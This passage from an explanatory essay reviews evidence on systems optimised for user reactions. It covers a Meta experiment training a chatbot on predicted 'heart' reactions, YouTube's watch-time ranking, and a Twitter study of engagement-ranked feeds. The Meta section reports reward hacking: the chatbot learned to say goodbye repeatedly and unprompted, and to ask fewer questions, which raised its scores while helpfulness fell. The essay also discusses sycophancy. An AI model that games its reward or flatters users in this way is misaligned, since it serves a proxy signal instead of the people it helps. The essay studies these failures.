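Meta ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart. Users had given hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, often at the end of a friendly conversation. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3) alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

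| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. It also learned to end conversations. Replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't asked to leave. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

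Before the reward model was used in training, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts that users gave, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts. Even so, it rewarded an unhelpful habit, and training encouraged that habit. Han and colleagues had made sure that the model's scores depended little on length, and the replies did not become noticeably longer, but the chatbot learned a different shortcut to higher scores.

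Because the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, this test supports a causal claim that OpenAI's experience can't. But it did not measure sycophancy, and the helpfulness scores came from another reward model instead of users. A similar experiment on sycophancy would need prompts containing known mistakes and a measure of whether each version corrected them.

### Recommender systems trained on engagement

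Recommender systems choose among existing items instead of writing new ones. Many predict which items a person will click on, watch or share, and put the most likely ones first. This resembles best-of-$n$ sampling with a reward model, except that people made the candidates. If optimising for people's immediate reactions also causes problems in recommender systems, those problems aren't specific to systems that generate language.

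YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that the site's search and suggestions had been designed to increase views, which rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks. The company changed them to favour videos that people kept watching after clicking. Watch time is better evidence of interest than a click, but it is still a reaction to what the system showed, and people can regret watching something even if they watched it for an hour.

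The evidence from Twitter is better because researchers could compare two feeds for the same person. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 users to judge the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The posts appeared in random order.

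Posts chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users valued the ranking's posts slightly more overall (0.06), but valued its political posts less (−0.18). Experiments at Twitter had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. As with GPT-4o, the signal the company could easily measure rose while something else that users cared about got worse.

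Without the chronological feed, the researchers could not have separated the ranking's effect from users' own choices. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts received more engagement, but users might have followed emotional people. Later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme political videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there. As evidence about chatbots, the number of flattering conversations that people share online has the same limitation, because it depends on who uses a chatbot, what they ask and which replies they post.

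The chronological feed was an imperfect control. Users may have followed some accounts because Twitter's ranking had shown those accounts to them earlier, and they may have wanted more emotional posts than they usually got from the people they followed. Milli and colleagues therefore also built a feed from the ten posts each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and fewer hostile posts than Twitter's ranked feed.

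But most of that improvement came from removing posts by the other political side and hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The pool was limited to about twenty posts per user, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected, so a larger pool might have given a better result. Still, when users said what they wanted instead of reacting to posts, they mostly asked to see more people who agreed with them. Tweets are mostly text, but the ranking system wrote none of them, so a system can tell people what they want to hear without generating any text.
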